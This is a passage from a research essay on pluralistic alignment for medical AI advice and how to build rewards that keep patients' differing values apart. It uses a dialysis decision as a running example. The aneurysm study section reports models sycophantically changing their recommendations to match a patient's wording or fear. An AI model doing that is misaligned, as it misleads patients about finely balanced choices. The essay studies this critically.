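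P(M answers x with y) = P(a member of G answers x with y).

In the running case, an Overton answer might read: "You have three reasonable options. You could prepare for dialysis, try it for three months and then decide again, or have conservative care, which treats your symptoms without dialysis. In one review, 62 out of 100 older patients who had dialysis were alive after two years, compared with 44 out of 100 who didn't have it, though the groups may have differed in health from the start. Dialysis usually takes three sessions a week, and people who go without it spend less time in hospital."

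A steerable answer would use what the patient has said about herself: "You would rather have time at home than live a few months longer, so conservative care seems to fit you best. I'd like to know if you would accept dialysis as long as you could still look after yourself, because my advice might change."

For a distributional answer, designers must first choose G. Suppose it is the group of 25 doctors from the earlier example, 18 of whom would recommend preparing for dialysis. The assistant would write "I recommend that you start preparing for dialysis" in 72% of conversations and recommend conservative care in the other 28%. Each patient would see only one of these answers and would not be told about the other.

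### Overton answers and the patient who wants guidance

Overton answers suit patient information because patients are entitled to hear about reasonable alternatives. But the definition needs to change for medicine, because it admits any answer that enough people believe. A herbal cleanse for kidney failure would qualify if it became popular. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. That helps, but "support" can mean trial evidence or just popularity. It would be safer to include only answers within the acceptable range, which would exclude the cleanse however many people believed in it.

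The other problem is that an Overton answer doesn't recommend an option, which is the help many patients most want. A tired woman who asks what she should do gets three options and some percentages. A recommendation for her has to be based on her values, which requires a steerable answer. Adding a recommendation to the end of an Overton answer isn't enough by itself, because the models in ValuePrism discussed both sides of a dilemma and still nearly always chose the same side.

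### What steering requires

Steering fits preference-sensitive decisions because it is up to the patient to rank the acceptable options. It depends on getting her values right, and a mistake is harder to notice than in a general answer because the advice will sound written for her. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can also react to a condition it is given without being faithful to it. For example, an assistant told that she values time at home might mention her garden but recommend what it would have recommended anyway.

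One way to steer an assistant is to separate the facts about the options from the patient's priorities. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method in which a language model scores each option once on every attribute, and a distance function then picks the option whose scores are closest to a person's target. The same scores can be reused for any number of people. Suppose conservative care scores 0.9 for time at home and 0.4 for length of life, while preparing for dialysis scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the woman's target is 0.9 and 0.3, the function picks conservative care, because its straight-line distance from her target is 0.1, compared with 0.58 for dialysis.

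The rule goes wrong if a new treatment scores 0.9 and 0.8. The treatment would give her as much time at home and a longer life, but it is 0.5 away from her target, so the rule still ranks conservative care first. Distance works for matching a style of decision-making, but a weighted sum like the one in ValuePrism is better for outcomes that people want more of.

Steering also needs fixed limits. Sorensen and colleagues note that designers must decide which attributes a model may follow, and they worry that this choice, like the choice of an Overton window, could be arbitrary. In medicine, the division of authority already settles much of this. The patient's values may change the ranking, but they must not change the survival figures, add the cleanse to the acceptable options or move her up a waiting list.

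### Sampling advice from doctors' votes

Distributional pluralism is useful when the question is about a population. A health service could use a model to try out a survey before sending it to patients, and a teacher could simulate the spread of opinion on a hospital committee. Sorensen and colleagues mention both simulation and survey design, but add that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

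If the assistant samples its answers, two women with the same illness and the same wishes could get opposite recommendations by chance.

The best defense of sampling is that patients with the same condition can already get different advice, depending on which nephrologist they see. Sampling would at least let some patients hear the minority's advice, which they would never get from a model that always gave the majority's. It would also give every patient the same chance of hearing it, whereas now that chance depends on where they live.

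This is a good argument against a single fixed recommendation, but a poor one for the lottery. In the earlier calculation about asking one more question, always advising dialysis gave an average of 19.5 months at home, and always advising conservative care gave 20. Sampling in the doctors' proportions gives 0.72 × 19.5 + 0.28 × 20, or about 19.6. Asking the patient gives 20.8, even if one in five patients answers wrongly. The lottery does no better than fixed advice because it ignores what the question would reveal about the patient, which should decide the recommendation. A nephrologist can also explain to a patient why he recommends a treatment, whereas a sampled recommendation is chosen by chance.

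If it is worth knowing that doctors disagree, the assistant can tell the patient. Randomising treatment is defensible when patients agree to it so that researchers can learn which option works better, as participants did in the Prepare for Kidney Care trial.

### VITAL and EthosAgents

The main benchmark for the three modes in health comes from Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*. They collected items from existing opinion surveys and collections of moral scenarios, then used a language model, FLAN-T5, to keep those about health on which people disagree. People who checked a tenth of the result judged 80% of it to be about health. The final set has 18,846 items:

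| Mode | Items | What the model must do | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 1,649 situations, such as "Abstain from vaccination" | Write about the situation | Share of listed values that another model finds in the text |
| Steerable | 11,952 situations and 3,388 survey questions | Answer according to a stated value or demographic group | Share of correct answers |
| Distributional | 1,857 multiple-choice questions | Assign probabilities to the options | Jensen–Shannon distance from a target, where lower is better |

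Shetty and colleagues tested eight models. They compared two methods that use several models against plain prompting and against prompting with an added instruction to reflect diverse values. In one of the multi-model methods, ModPlural, six smaller models trained on news and social media with different political leanings first write comments, which the main model then combines.

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) introduces EthosAgents, a method that replaces the six trained models with invented personas. A language model writes six personas for each situation, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role such as patient or carer. Another model writes a comment of about 180 words from each persona's point of view. The main model then summarises the comments for an Overton answer, picks the most relevant comment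 for a steerable answer, or combines the probabilities resulting from the comments for a distributional answer.

The Overton scores give the percentage of listed values that each answer covered:

| Model | Plain | Told to reflect diverse values | ModPlural | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
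| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

EthosAgents covered more values than the plain model in five of the seven cases. Zhong and colleagues left the second column, which adds one sentence of instruction, out of their comparison. That sentence did better than EthosAgents' six personas for most of these models. EthosAgents did better in only three cases, once by a fraction of a point.

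With EthosAgents, most models reached 58% to 67% on steerable items, and Zhong and colleagues report that every model also came closest to the distributional targets with this method. Training for chat seems to make models worse at the distributional mode. On one set of VITAL's questions, the distance was 0.15 to 0.23 before chat training and 0.25 to 0.41 after it, when the models concentrated their probability on fewer options. All these models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants and matter less than the design of the test.

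### What agreement with surveys can test

Many of VITAL's questions have little to do with advising a patient. One is how often the respondent worries about the cost of health care, and another is whether doctors will soon rely on computers for most diagnoses. When a model answers as a given demographic group would, it has predicted that group's opinion. This is useful for planning a survey, but it isn't evidence that the model can recommend a treatment.

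Some targets are assigned without polling anyone. For the moral scenarios, the target is 100% to 0% if the source dataset marked the case as unambiguous, and 50% to 50% if it marked it as ambiguous. Nobody measured whether people split evenly on giving a dying grandmother a lethal drug, for example. Even when the target comes from a poll, a model can match the overall result while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reversed the two groups' answers would still match the overall 50%, but it would be badly wrong about both groups.

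Answers score higher on the Overton measure for mentioning values, and Shetty and colleagues found that longer answers tended to score higher. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", they preferred an answer that discussed cultural and religious beliefs to one that told the person to seek medical advice, which they criticised for leaving out autonomy and religion. Someone who gave away an only kidney would need dialysis or a transplant to stay alive. A clinician would expect the answer to start with that fact, but counting the values it mentions would not show whether it does.

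VITAL measures whether a model can identify the values people bring to health questions, a step that comes before giving advice. A test of clinical advice would have to give the model a patient with stated trade-offs and a known set of acceptable options, then check that the facts are right and that the recommendation follows from what the patient said.

### Steering models in medical triage

The most direct experiments on steering in medicine concern triage, deciding which patient to treat first. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models which patient in each of 200 pairs a full clinic should see first, and compared their choices with his own as a doctor. Agreement was poor. After he showed the models 100 of his decisions on other pairs, GPT-4o's agreement (κ) rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced's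 fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05.

In an easier task, with patients from groups of clearly different severity, Claude had matched him perfectly. When he changed the rule so that anyone with eye pain came first, Claude's κ dropped to 0.31, and adding examples did not raise it. These models date from 2024 and the standard was one man's judgment, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still show that trying to steer a model can make it less faithful. Developers would miss this if they checked only that its answers had changed.

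Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* that describing a value in words worked better than giving examples. They wrote 62 triage scenarios around six attributes of the person deciding, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well). They told each model to decide like someone high or low in one attribute. With Llama 2 13B, the share of matching choices rose from about 50% to 80% when the target was high and to 76% when it was low.

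Sampling raised these figures to 83% and 86%. The researchers sampled five answers under the "high" description and five under the "low" one, then subtracted each option's "low" votes from its "high" votes. Suppose option A gets three "high" votes and four "low" votes, while B gets two and one. A's score is 3 − 4 = −1 and B's is 2 − 1 = 1, so the method picks B. The subtraction removes the model's general tendency to choose A and keeps the effect of the description. Not every model benefited, and Falcon-7B hardly improved.

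Later models gave similar results on the same scenarios. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 66% to 75% with descriptions alone, and 83% with Kaleido, a model built to judge how values bear on a choice. The scenarios are easy to interpret because their writers deliberately made the link between option and attribute obvious. Some attributes also have very few scenarios, and Kaleido's perfect score for following protocol is based on only three.

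The work continued under In the Moment, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a system in which a language model scores the options and a separate regression makes the choice. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports that 64 military medical staff, in forced choices, preferred to delegate to an AI matched to their own priorities over an unmatched one 85% of the time. Alignment also correlated weakly (about 0.2) with how much they trusted an AI. British and American researchers ran further field trials in which participants learned only afterwards that they had dealt with AI. The results were still being analysed when UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* appeared.

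These experiments steer the AI towards the medic's own preferences. The attributes in the DARPA work include how far the medic favours casualties from his own unit and those who were not to blame for what happened. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car hits a thief and a man who tried to stop him. The thief has the worse injuries, and the unsteered model treats him first. When steered towards moral desert, the model treats the other man first because he has more "moral merit". The steering worked as intended, but a medic has no authority to make that decision, since public rules should govern scarce treatment. People may well trust an AI that shares their bias, so designers can't rely on trust to decide which attributes to allow.

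### A patient's fear and a model's advice

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, August 2026) tested what happens when the patient changes the wording without trying to steer the answer. The study used 67 real cases of an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may bleed. Doctors can watch it, clip it in open surgery, or fill it with a coil passed through a blood vessel. A hospital team had advised watching in 49 cases and treatment in 18.

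The researchers wrote four versions of each case with the same clinical facts: one as a doctor's description, one in the patient's own voice, and two in the patient's voice with added fear, either of treatment or of going untreated. They asked each model five times and took the majority answer. The counts below are out of 67, and the remaining answers advised watching.

| Wording | Gemini 3 Pro: clip / coil / no commitment | Claude Opus 4.6: clip / coil / no commitment | ChatGPT-5.4: clip / coil / no commitment |
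|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's description | 17 / 15 / 0 | 9 / 14 / 0 | 17 / 12 / 0 |
| Patient, neutral | 5 / 16 / 4 | 5 / 19 / 4 | 8 / 21 / 0 |
| Patient, afraid of treatment | 3 / 21 / 1 | 2 / 13 / 13 | 7 / 22 / 1 |
| Patient, afraid of going untreated | 3 / 17 / 6 | 3 / 16 / 7 | 4 / 28 / 0 |

Depending on the model and the comparison, 78% to 97% of definite answers kept the same management. But the three models together recommended clipping 43 times when the doctor was the narrator and only 18 times when the patient was. The neutral version gave the models no new facts or values, so nothing in it could justify the change.

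The effect of a patient's fear is harder to judge. Narayan and colleagues describe the changes as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When fear changed the recommended management, it moved the advice away from the team's decision 18 times and towards it 10 times. Yet patients who feared treatment didn't get more advice to avoid it, since switches from treating to watching were about as common as switches the other way. The clearest effect was that Claude no longer gave a firm recommendation in ten cases where it had recommended treatment. Narayan and colleagues regard this as a failure to guide an anxious patient and attribute it to Claude's training, an explanation they did not test. Holding back could also be sensible if the model then asked what the patient was afraid of.

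The team's decision is an imperfect standard here too, because it was made for the real patients, before the researchers added the fears. Someone who would worry every day about an untreated aneurysm has a reason to prefer treatment, and a good adviser would take that into account.

When patients feared going untreated, 85% of Gemini's replies opened with empathy, and these replies had the highest density of confident wording in the study. A frightened reader would struggle to tell from them that the decision was finely balanced.

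### Values, flattery and stereotypes

Steering, flattery and stereotyping all make the answer depend on the patient, but they use different information. An assistant that steers uses what the patient has said about the outcomes she cares about. One that flatters uses her mood or the opinion she wants confirmed. One that stereotypes infers her values from her age, income or religion.

Following a patient's values differs from flattering her when those values conflict with what she hopes to hear. Suppose she expects to live 25 months with dialysis and 20 without it, and says that a month on dialysis is worth 0.9 of a month at home without it. She adds that she hopes the assistant will agree that dialysis is pointless. Her own figures favour dialysis, because 25 months on it are worth 22.5 months without it, which is more than 20. A flattering assistant would agree with her anyway, while one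 that follows her values would tell her about the conflict and ask whether the 0.9 is wrong or something else is putting her off. The decision remains hers, and she may still refuse dialysis.

Stereotypes are worth avoiding for practical as well as moral reasons, because telling a model which group someone belongs to can make its answers less accurate. Ravichandran and colleagues told models which region, education or income group to answer for in opinion surveys. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points, far less than when they described a value for the models to use in triage. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy for people earning $100,000 or more fell from 70% to 56% when the prompt included their income. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes hide differences among the people they describe. The assistant should use age to estimate survival, but it can't tell from age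 whether this woman would rather be at home.

A matching recommendation does not show that a model is following the intended policy. In one domain, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process followed that policy. An assistant might recommend conservative care to the 78-year-old because of what she said about hospitals, or because it gives little weight to old people's lives. Telling these reasons apart requires changing the case, for example to a woman of the same age who wants every possible month.

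### Panels of several models

Using several models may avoid dependence on one set of values. The aneurysm study gives some support for this because the models did not all share the same bias. ChatGPT recommended treatment significantly more often than the hospital team under all four wordings, Gemini did so only with the doctor's description, and Claude never did. However, no model was significantly biased towards too little treatment, so combining their answers would not reliably cancel out errors. A clinician who sees three models disagree at least knows that the case needs a closer look.

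Combining the answers is harder than collecting them. In VITAL, the comments from ModPlural's six models covered about 48% of the listed values between them, while the final summaries covered only 15% to 25%. Part of the gap arises because the measure favours longer texts, but Shetty and colleagues also found that the position of the comments biased the summarising model. A summary can therefore omit the minority view the panel was meant to supply.

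Adding more members brings diminishing returns. With EthosAgents and Qwen2.5-7B, coverage was 38.0% with one persona, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. Personas generated by a single model also share its blind spots. In one situation Zhong and colleagues examined, refusing to share junk food with a very obese person, the answers from at least three of the six personas were based mainly on health. Separate models are more independent, but they can still favor the same value, as they did with autonomy in ValuePrism.

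The main problem with a panel of models is that it leaves open what to do when they disagree. A majority vote reduces the panel to one pooled judgment again, and a random draw again leaves the answer to chance. If two models suggest dialysis and one suggests conservative care, the count gives the 78-year-old patient no reason to prefer either. The assistant can instead use the disagreement to identify which value the choice depends on, then ask her about it.

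### Matching modes to tasks

An assistant can combine the modes in one conversation. For the 78-year-old, it could briefly list the three acceptable options, ask what matters most to her, and then recommend the option that best fits her answer. It should support her nephrologist in the same way, using her values rather than his.

In an emergency, there is no time to survey differing views. If the patient writes that she has chest pain and can hardly breathe, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance. Her earlier wishes still count, so it should also remind her or her daughter to tell the crew about any written refusal of dialysis.

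A health service planning how many dialysis places to fund can use distributions of opinion, provided they come from people and someone checks them group by group. An ethics committee needs the range of defensible positions with the reasons for each. It could also ask the assistant to argue one position at a time, which would help members test a view that none of them holds.

| Task | Suitable mode | What the assistant does | Main safeguard |
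|---|---|---|---|
| Patient information | Overton | Sets out the acceptable options, with the evidence for each | Evidence and professional standards set the window, not popularity |
| Decision support | Steerable, after a short Overton answer | Recommends the option that fits the patient's stated values | Facts and acceptable range stay fixed, and the patient can correct the values |
| Emergencies | None at first; steerable only to known wishes | Gives one clear instruction based on protocol | Valid earlier refusals still apply |
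| Population policy | Distributional | Estimates how views vary across the population | Survey data from real people, checked by subgroup; an accountable body decides |
| Support for an ethics committee | Overton, with steerable arguments on request | Presents each defensible position and its reasons | No vote by models, and the committee sees minority views in full |

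## Building the reward

An assistant can learn to recommend different options to patients with different values only if its reward depends on those values. A pooled reward does not depend on them, and the training settings determine how much the assistant exaggerates the majority's view.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that recommends conservative care to one that recommends preparing for dialysis. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this split with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for where training with a drift penalty ends up if it reaches its optimum:

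π(answer) = π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

As before, π₀ is the starting probability and β the strength of the penalty, while Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With an even start and β = 0.1, the settings used earlier for the split among ethicists, the odds in favour of conservative care become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so the assistant recommends it about 98% of the time. Other settings give very different results from the same votes:

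| Share of answers recommending conservative care before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1. Equal starting probabilities seem to be rare. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, the starting model often put nearly all its probability on one of the two. An answer that starts with almost no probability can stay rare however many raters like it, a result they call preference collapse.

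Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a term, −ln π(answer), that rewards variety. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r), so a 60% preference stays at 60%. In their experiments, a measure of the mismatch between model and reward fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. This is useful for simulating a population, but the model would pick the 78-year-old's recommendation at random, weighted by these probabilities.

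### Votes and welfare

Votes also leave out how much each person has at stake. Suppose that, compared with the dialysis answer, the conservative answer makes 60% of people better off by 1 unit and the other 40% worse off by 3. The average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If everyone always votes for the answer that is better for them, the conservative answer still wins 60 to 40, and the trained model gives it 98% of the time. The votes would be the same if the minority lost only 0.1.

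Raters who choose inconsistently reveal more about how strongly they feel. If each rater instead chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the gap, 73% of the majority and 5% of the minority would pick the conservative answer. That is 46% overall, so the pooled reward would now favour dialysis. But developers can't rely on people with firm views to choose inconsistently.

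*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Its example is a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training removes the information, which greatly harms the few who need it. In medicine, the hidden context could be a rater's fear of hospitals or experience of dialysis.

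They prove that, with enough data and a flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

Borda(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

This can produce surprising rankings when there are more than two answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank conservative care first, a three-month trial second and open-ended dialysis third. The other 40% rank the trial first, open-ended dialysis second and conservative care third.

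| Answer | Beats conservative care | Beats trial | Beats open-ended dialysis | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative care | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Three-month trial | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Open-ended dialysis | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The trial gets the highest score even though 60% of raters prefer conservative care to it. If the developer had left out open-ended dialysis, which nobody prefers to the trial, conservative care would have won. The result is defensible, since nobody ranks the trial last and 40% rank conservative care last. But the reward depends on which answers the developer happened to include. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a paper on voting principles for reward models, cites work showing that reweighting the comparisons can at least stop near-copies of an answer from changing the outcome.

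Raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% pretend to like the trial least, its score falls to 0.40 and conservative care wins with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters with a stake in the model have a reason to misreport this way.

The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average welfare under some conditions, for instance when people's differences from the average are distributed the same way for every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average welfare from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it collects.

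Average welfare is a doubtful target, because the figures of +1 and −3 assume that one person's unit equals another's. People's choices can't establish this, since someone who felt ten times as strongly about dialysis could still choose the same options. Using the 0-to-1 utility scale for everyone assumes that the distance between death and full health matters equally to all. That is a reasonable rule for sharing a budget, but it is a decision to treat people equally, not a measurement. A reward for advising one patient can avoid most of this problem, since it only has to compare her options by her own standards.

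### What voting theory can and cannot fix

Choosing a better voting rule helps only to a limited extent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options without regard to a third, and not simply copying one person's ranking. The Borda count violates the second condition, as the trial's victory shows.

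A rule called maximal lotteries avoids that particular result. It is based on a game in which two players each name an answer and score by how many more raters prefer theirs. The rule picks from a mix of answers that does at least as well as any opponent on average. In the example, it always picks conservative care, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would randomise among the three. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method based on this rule.

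In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. Let k measure how sharply raters' choices follow their utilities. Nash learning has a distortion of about k/2, and for large k no method can do much better if each rater supplies a single comparison. A pooled reward has a distortion of at least about k, and a drift penalty can make that grow exponentially. With k = 10, even the best method could deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility for some populations. These are worst cases, and methods may do much better with real raters. Gölz and colleagues also place everyone's utility on one scale from 0 to 1, so their guarantees assume that utilities can be compared between people.

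A linear reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. A rubric becomes one if developers fit its points to raters' rankings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a theorem that fitting such a model with Bradley–Terry can rank answer b above answer a even when every rater prefers a. The fitted model can also fail to match the majority's ranking when a linear reward could have produced it. The proof uses two answers with almost identical features. Comparing them hardly affects the fit, so other comparisons determine their order. For example, two answers might differ only in a short warning about a dangerous dose that every rater wants included.

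*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that unrestricted reward models do respect unanimity. For linear reward models, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that breaks these rules less often than ordinary fitting does. Respecting unanimity is valuable for safety criteria but doesn't help with the dialysis choice, on which raters split.

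### Rewards that keep people apart

The main alternatives keep some of what pooling discards, and most of them need more data than a pile of anonymous picks.

| Method | What it scores | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Each answer's average score and its spread | None |
| Jury weighting | The verdict of a panel with chosen members | Who each rater is, and many ratings from each |
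| Max–min over groups | The result for the worst-off group | Enough picks per rater to sort raters into groups |
| Conditional reward | How well an answer serves stated values | A record of each person's values |

**Keeping the distribution.** Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's score with a mean μ and a spread σ, and fit them with

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

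where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something hidden divides the raters. The researchers tested this and a related version on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. The share of variation that the answers themselves explained fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two halves, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for each half alone.

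Developers can make the reward more cautious by training on a low quantile of the reward distribution instead of its mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, the ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best cautious version did so 13% of the time, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness.

Caution works less well for the 78-year-old. Suppose recommending conservative care has a mean score of 1.3 and a spread of 1.0, while listing the options has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2. At the 1% quantile, recommending scores −1.03 and listing scores 0.53, so the assistant learns to list options and never recommend one, even after she has explained what she wants. The spread doesn't show who disagrees or why, and it doesn't separate conflicting values from careless ratings.

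**Jury weighting.** In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer decides how many seats each kind of person gets on a jury. The system draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries to judge toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

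For the dialysis question, suppose the system predicts that patients would rate answer B 8 out of 10, and that relatives and nephrologists would rate it 5. A jury of eight patients, two relatives and two nephrologists averages 7.0. Swapping the numbers of patients and nephrologists lowers that to 5.5. Jury weighting makes the developer state the jury's composition openly, which is better than letting the balance depend on who was recruited. But the verdict is still one score for all patients, and the predicted jurors can't ask questions or change their minds. The method seems better suited to identifying the range of acceptable answers than to ranking answers within it.

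**Max–min over groups.** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim to protect minorities by training for whichever group the assistant serves worst:

maximise over π: min over groups u of [average r_u(answer)] − β · drift

Their algorithm starts with several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts her choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats. At each later step of training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the assistant for that group.

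When two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered 10 to 1, the model's accuracy for it fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Both groups preferred answers from max–min training to the base model's in 54% to 60% of comparisons. But GPT-4 stood in for human raters, using preferences written to differ clearly, and real patients would be much harder to sort into groups.

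Max–min also has a mathematical problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. In the earlier example, if the dialysis answer is zero for both groups, conservative care gives them +1 and −3, so max–min chooses dialysis to avoid the −3. If conservative care is zero instead, dialysis gives them −1 and +3, so max–min chooses conservative care to avoid the −1. The advice reverses even though each group's difference between the options is the same. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only a weighted sum of people's rewards is sure to give the same best policy for every reward consistent with their choices. Max–min therefore needs a justified zero for each group. It would also protect a group that insisted on the herbal cleanse unless something else excluded that option.

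**Conditional rewards.** A conditional reward adds the person's values, v, to the formula:

P(A preferred to B, given v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, v) − r(B, v))))

Suppose the raters in the first example fall into two groups. The 60% who put time at home first pick conservative care 95% of the time, and the 40% who put longer life first pick it 7.5% of the time, which together give the same 60% majority. The pooled gap is still 0.405, a mild preference that neither group holds. The conditional gaps are 2.94 in favour of conservative care for the first group and 2.51 against it for the second. Training on the conditional gaps can push the assistant towards firm advice in both cases without ignoring either group.

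Someone has to supply v, and people may not have settled values to report. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build the reward for each person through a conversation:

1. The person criticises a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour.
2. A language model guesses which features mattered to her and suggests others she might consider.
3. She responds, and may revise her view.
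4. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to judge.
5. A language model that has the whole conversation then scores new behaviour.

In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a simple game behaved respectfully. The conversational reward matched their later judgments 68% of the time, compared with 59% without the reflective step. A reward trained on everyone's data did no better than chance. In the other, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, and reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. People agreed more on these dilemmas, and a small network trained on everyone's labels reached 77%. Pooling people's data is therefore sensible where they mostly agree.

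Neither task was medical, and a system with 68% accuracy would misjudge nearly a third of cases. Part of the error may come from the system's use of GPT-3.5, an older model. Several participants also changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions, so the system may shape the values it later applies.

### Written criteria and whose judgment they carry

Written criteria suit the parts of the advice that shouldn't vary with a patient's values, because developers and critics can read and correct them. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the largest set described here. They took 7,034 medical questions with pairs of answers from public data, and three physicians judged each pair independently. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to explain the majority's choice. One physician revised the criteria and another checked the result, for up to three rounds, until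 they agreed. The work involved 111 physicians and cost about $15,000.

The researchers and physicians then condensed the criteria into 119 reusable principles, such as stating the limits of advice given without an examination. They sorted the principles by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, which let them generate criteria for another 16,872 questions without asking physicians to write each criterion.

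Training on these criteria raised a small model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 27.2%, and a larger one's from 15.0% to 33.4%. The physicians' revisions added little to the score. On the original questions, the small model reached 21.2% with GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts and 22.9% with the revised criteria. The unrevised drafts led to a slightly higher score on a separate test of safety and ethics (85.3% against 81.7%).

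The physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of the pairs. On the other 44.8%, about 3,150 questions, a majority vote removed one physician's view before anyone wrote a criterion. Some dissenters had probably misread an answer, but others may have weighed the patient's interests differently, and the finished criteria don't distinguish between the two. Individual physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues treat the physicians' judgment as the better standard, which is reasonable for a drug interaction but much less so for a choice between more months of life and more time at home. None of the four dimensions used to sort the principles covers what the patient values.

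Developers can also put broad principles into a constitution, a written policy that guides a model's behaviour. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of including such texts in a model's instructions. Ten open models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 other ethics questions under four conditions: no constitution, principles from the American Medical Association, guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), or a short instruction to put avoiding harm first. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of the four principles of medical ethics.

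No text worked best for every model. On the clinical dilemmas, eight of the ten models got their highest overall score with the WHO guidance, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. The instruction to avoid harm lowered the autonomy score of eight models, so "first, do no harm" is not a neutral default. Yang and colleagues recommend testing each text on each model and rejecting any text that noticeably lowers the score for any principle. Their panel of models agreed fairly well with human scorers (a correlation of 0.76), but the scores measure how well an answer discusses a principle, which ValuePrism showed is a poor guide to what the model will recommend.

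AI companies' documents are more general. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to weigh welfare against autonomy when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, and generally to lean towards autonomy. In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to equip people with medical information without giving regulated advice. Either text would support an honest explanation of conservative care, but OpenAI's gives less support for telling the 78-year-old which option suits her. Both companies leave most of the weighing to training and to the model, and their staff chose the wording. Patients, clinicians and ethicists would need a way to challenge that wording before anyone could describe it as theirs.

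### Keeping raters' disagreement

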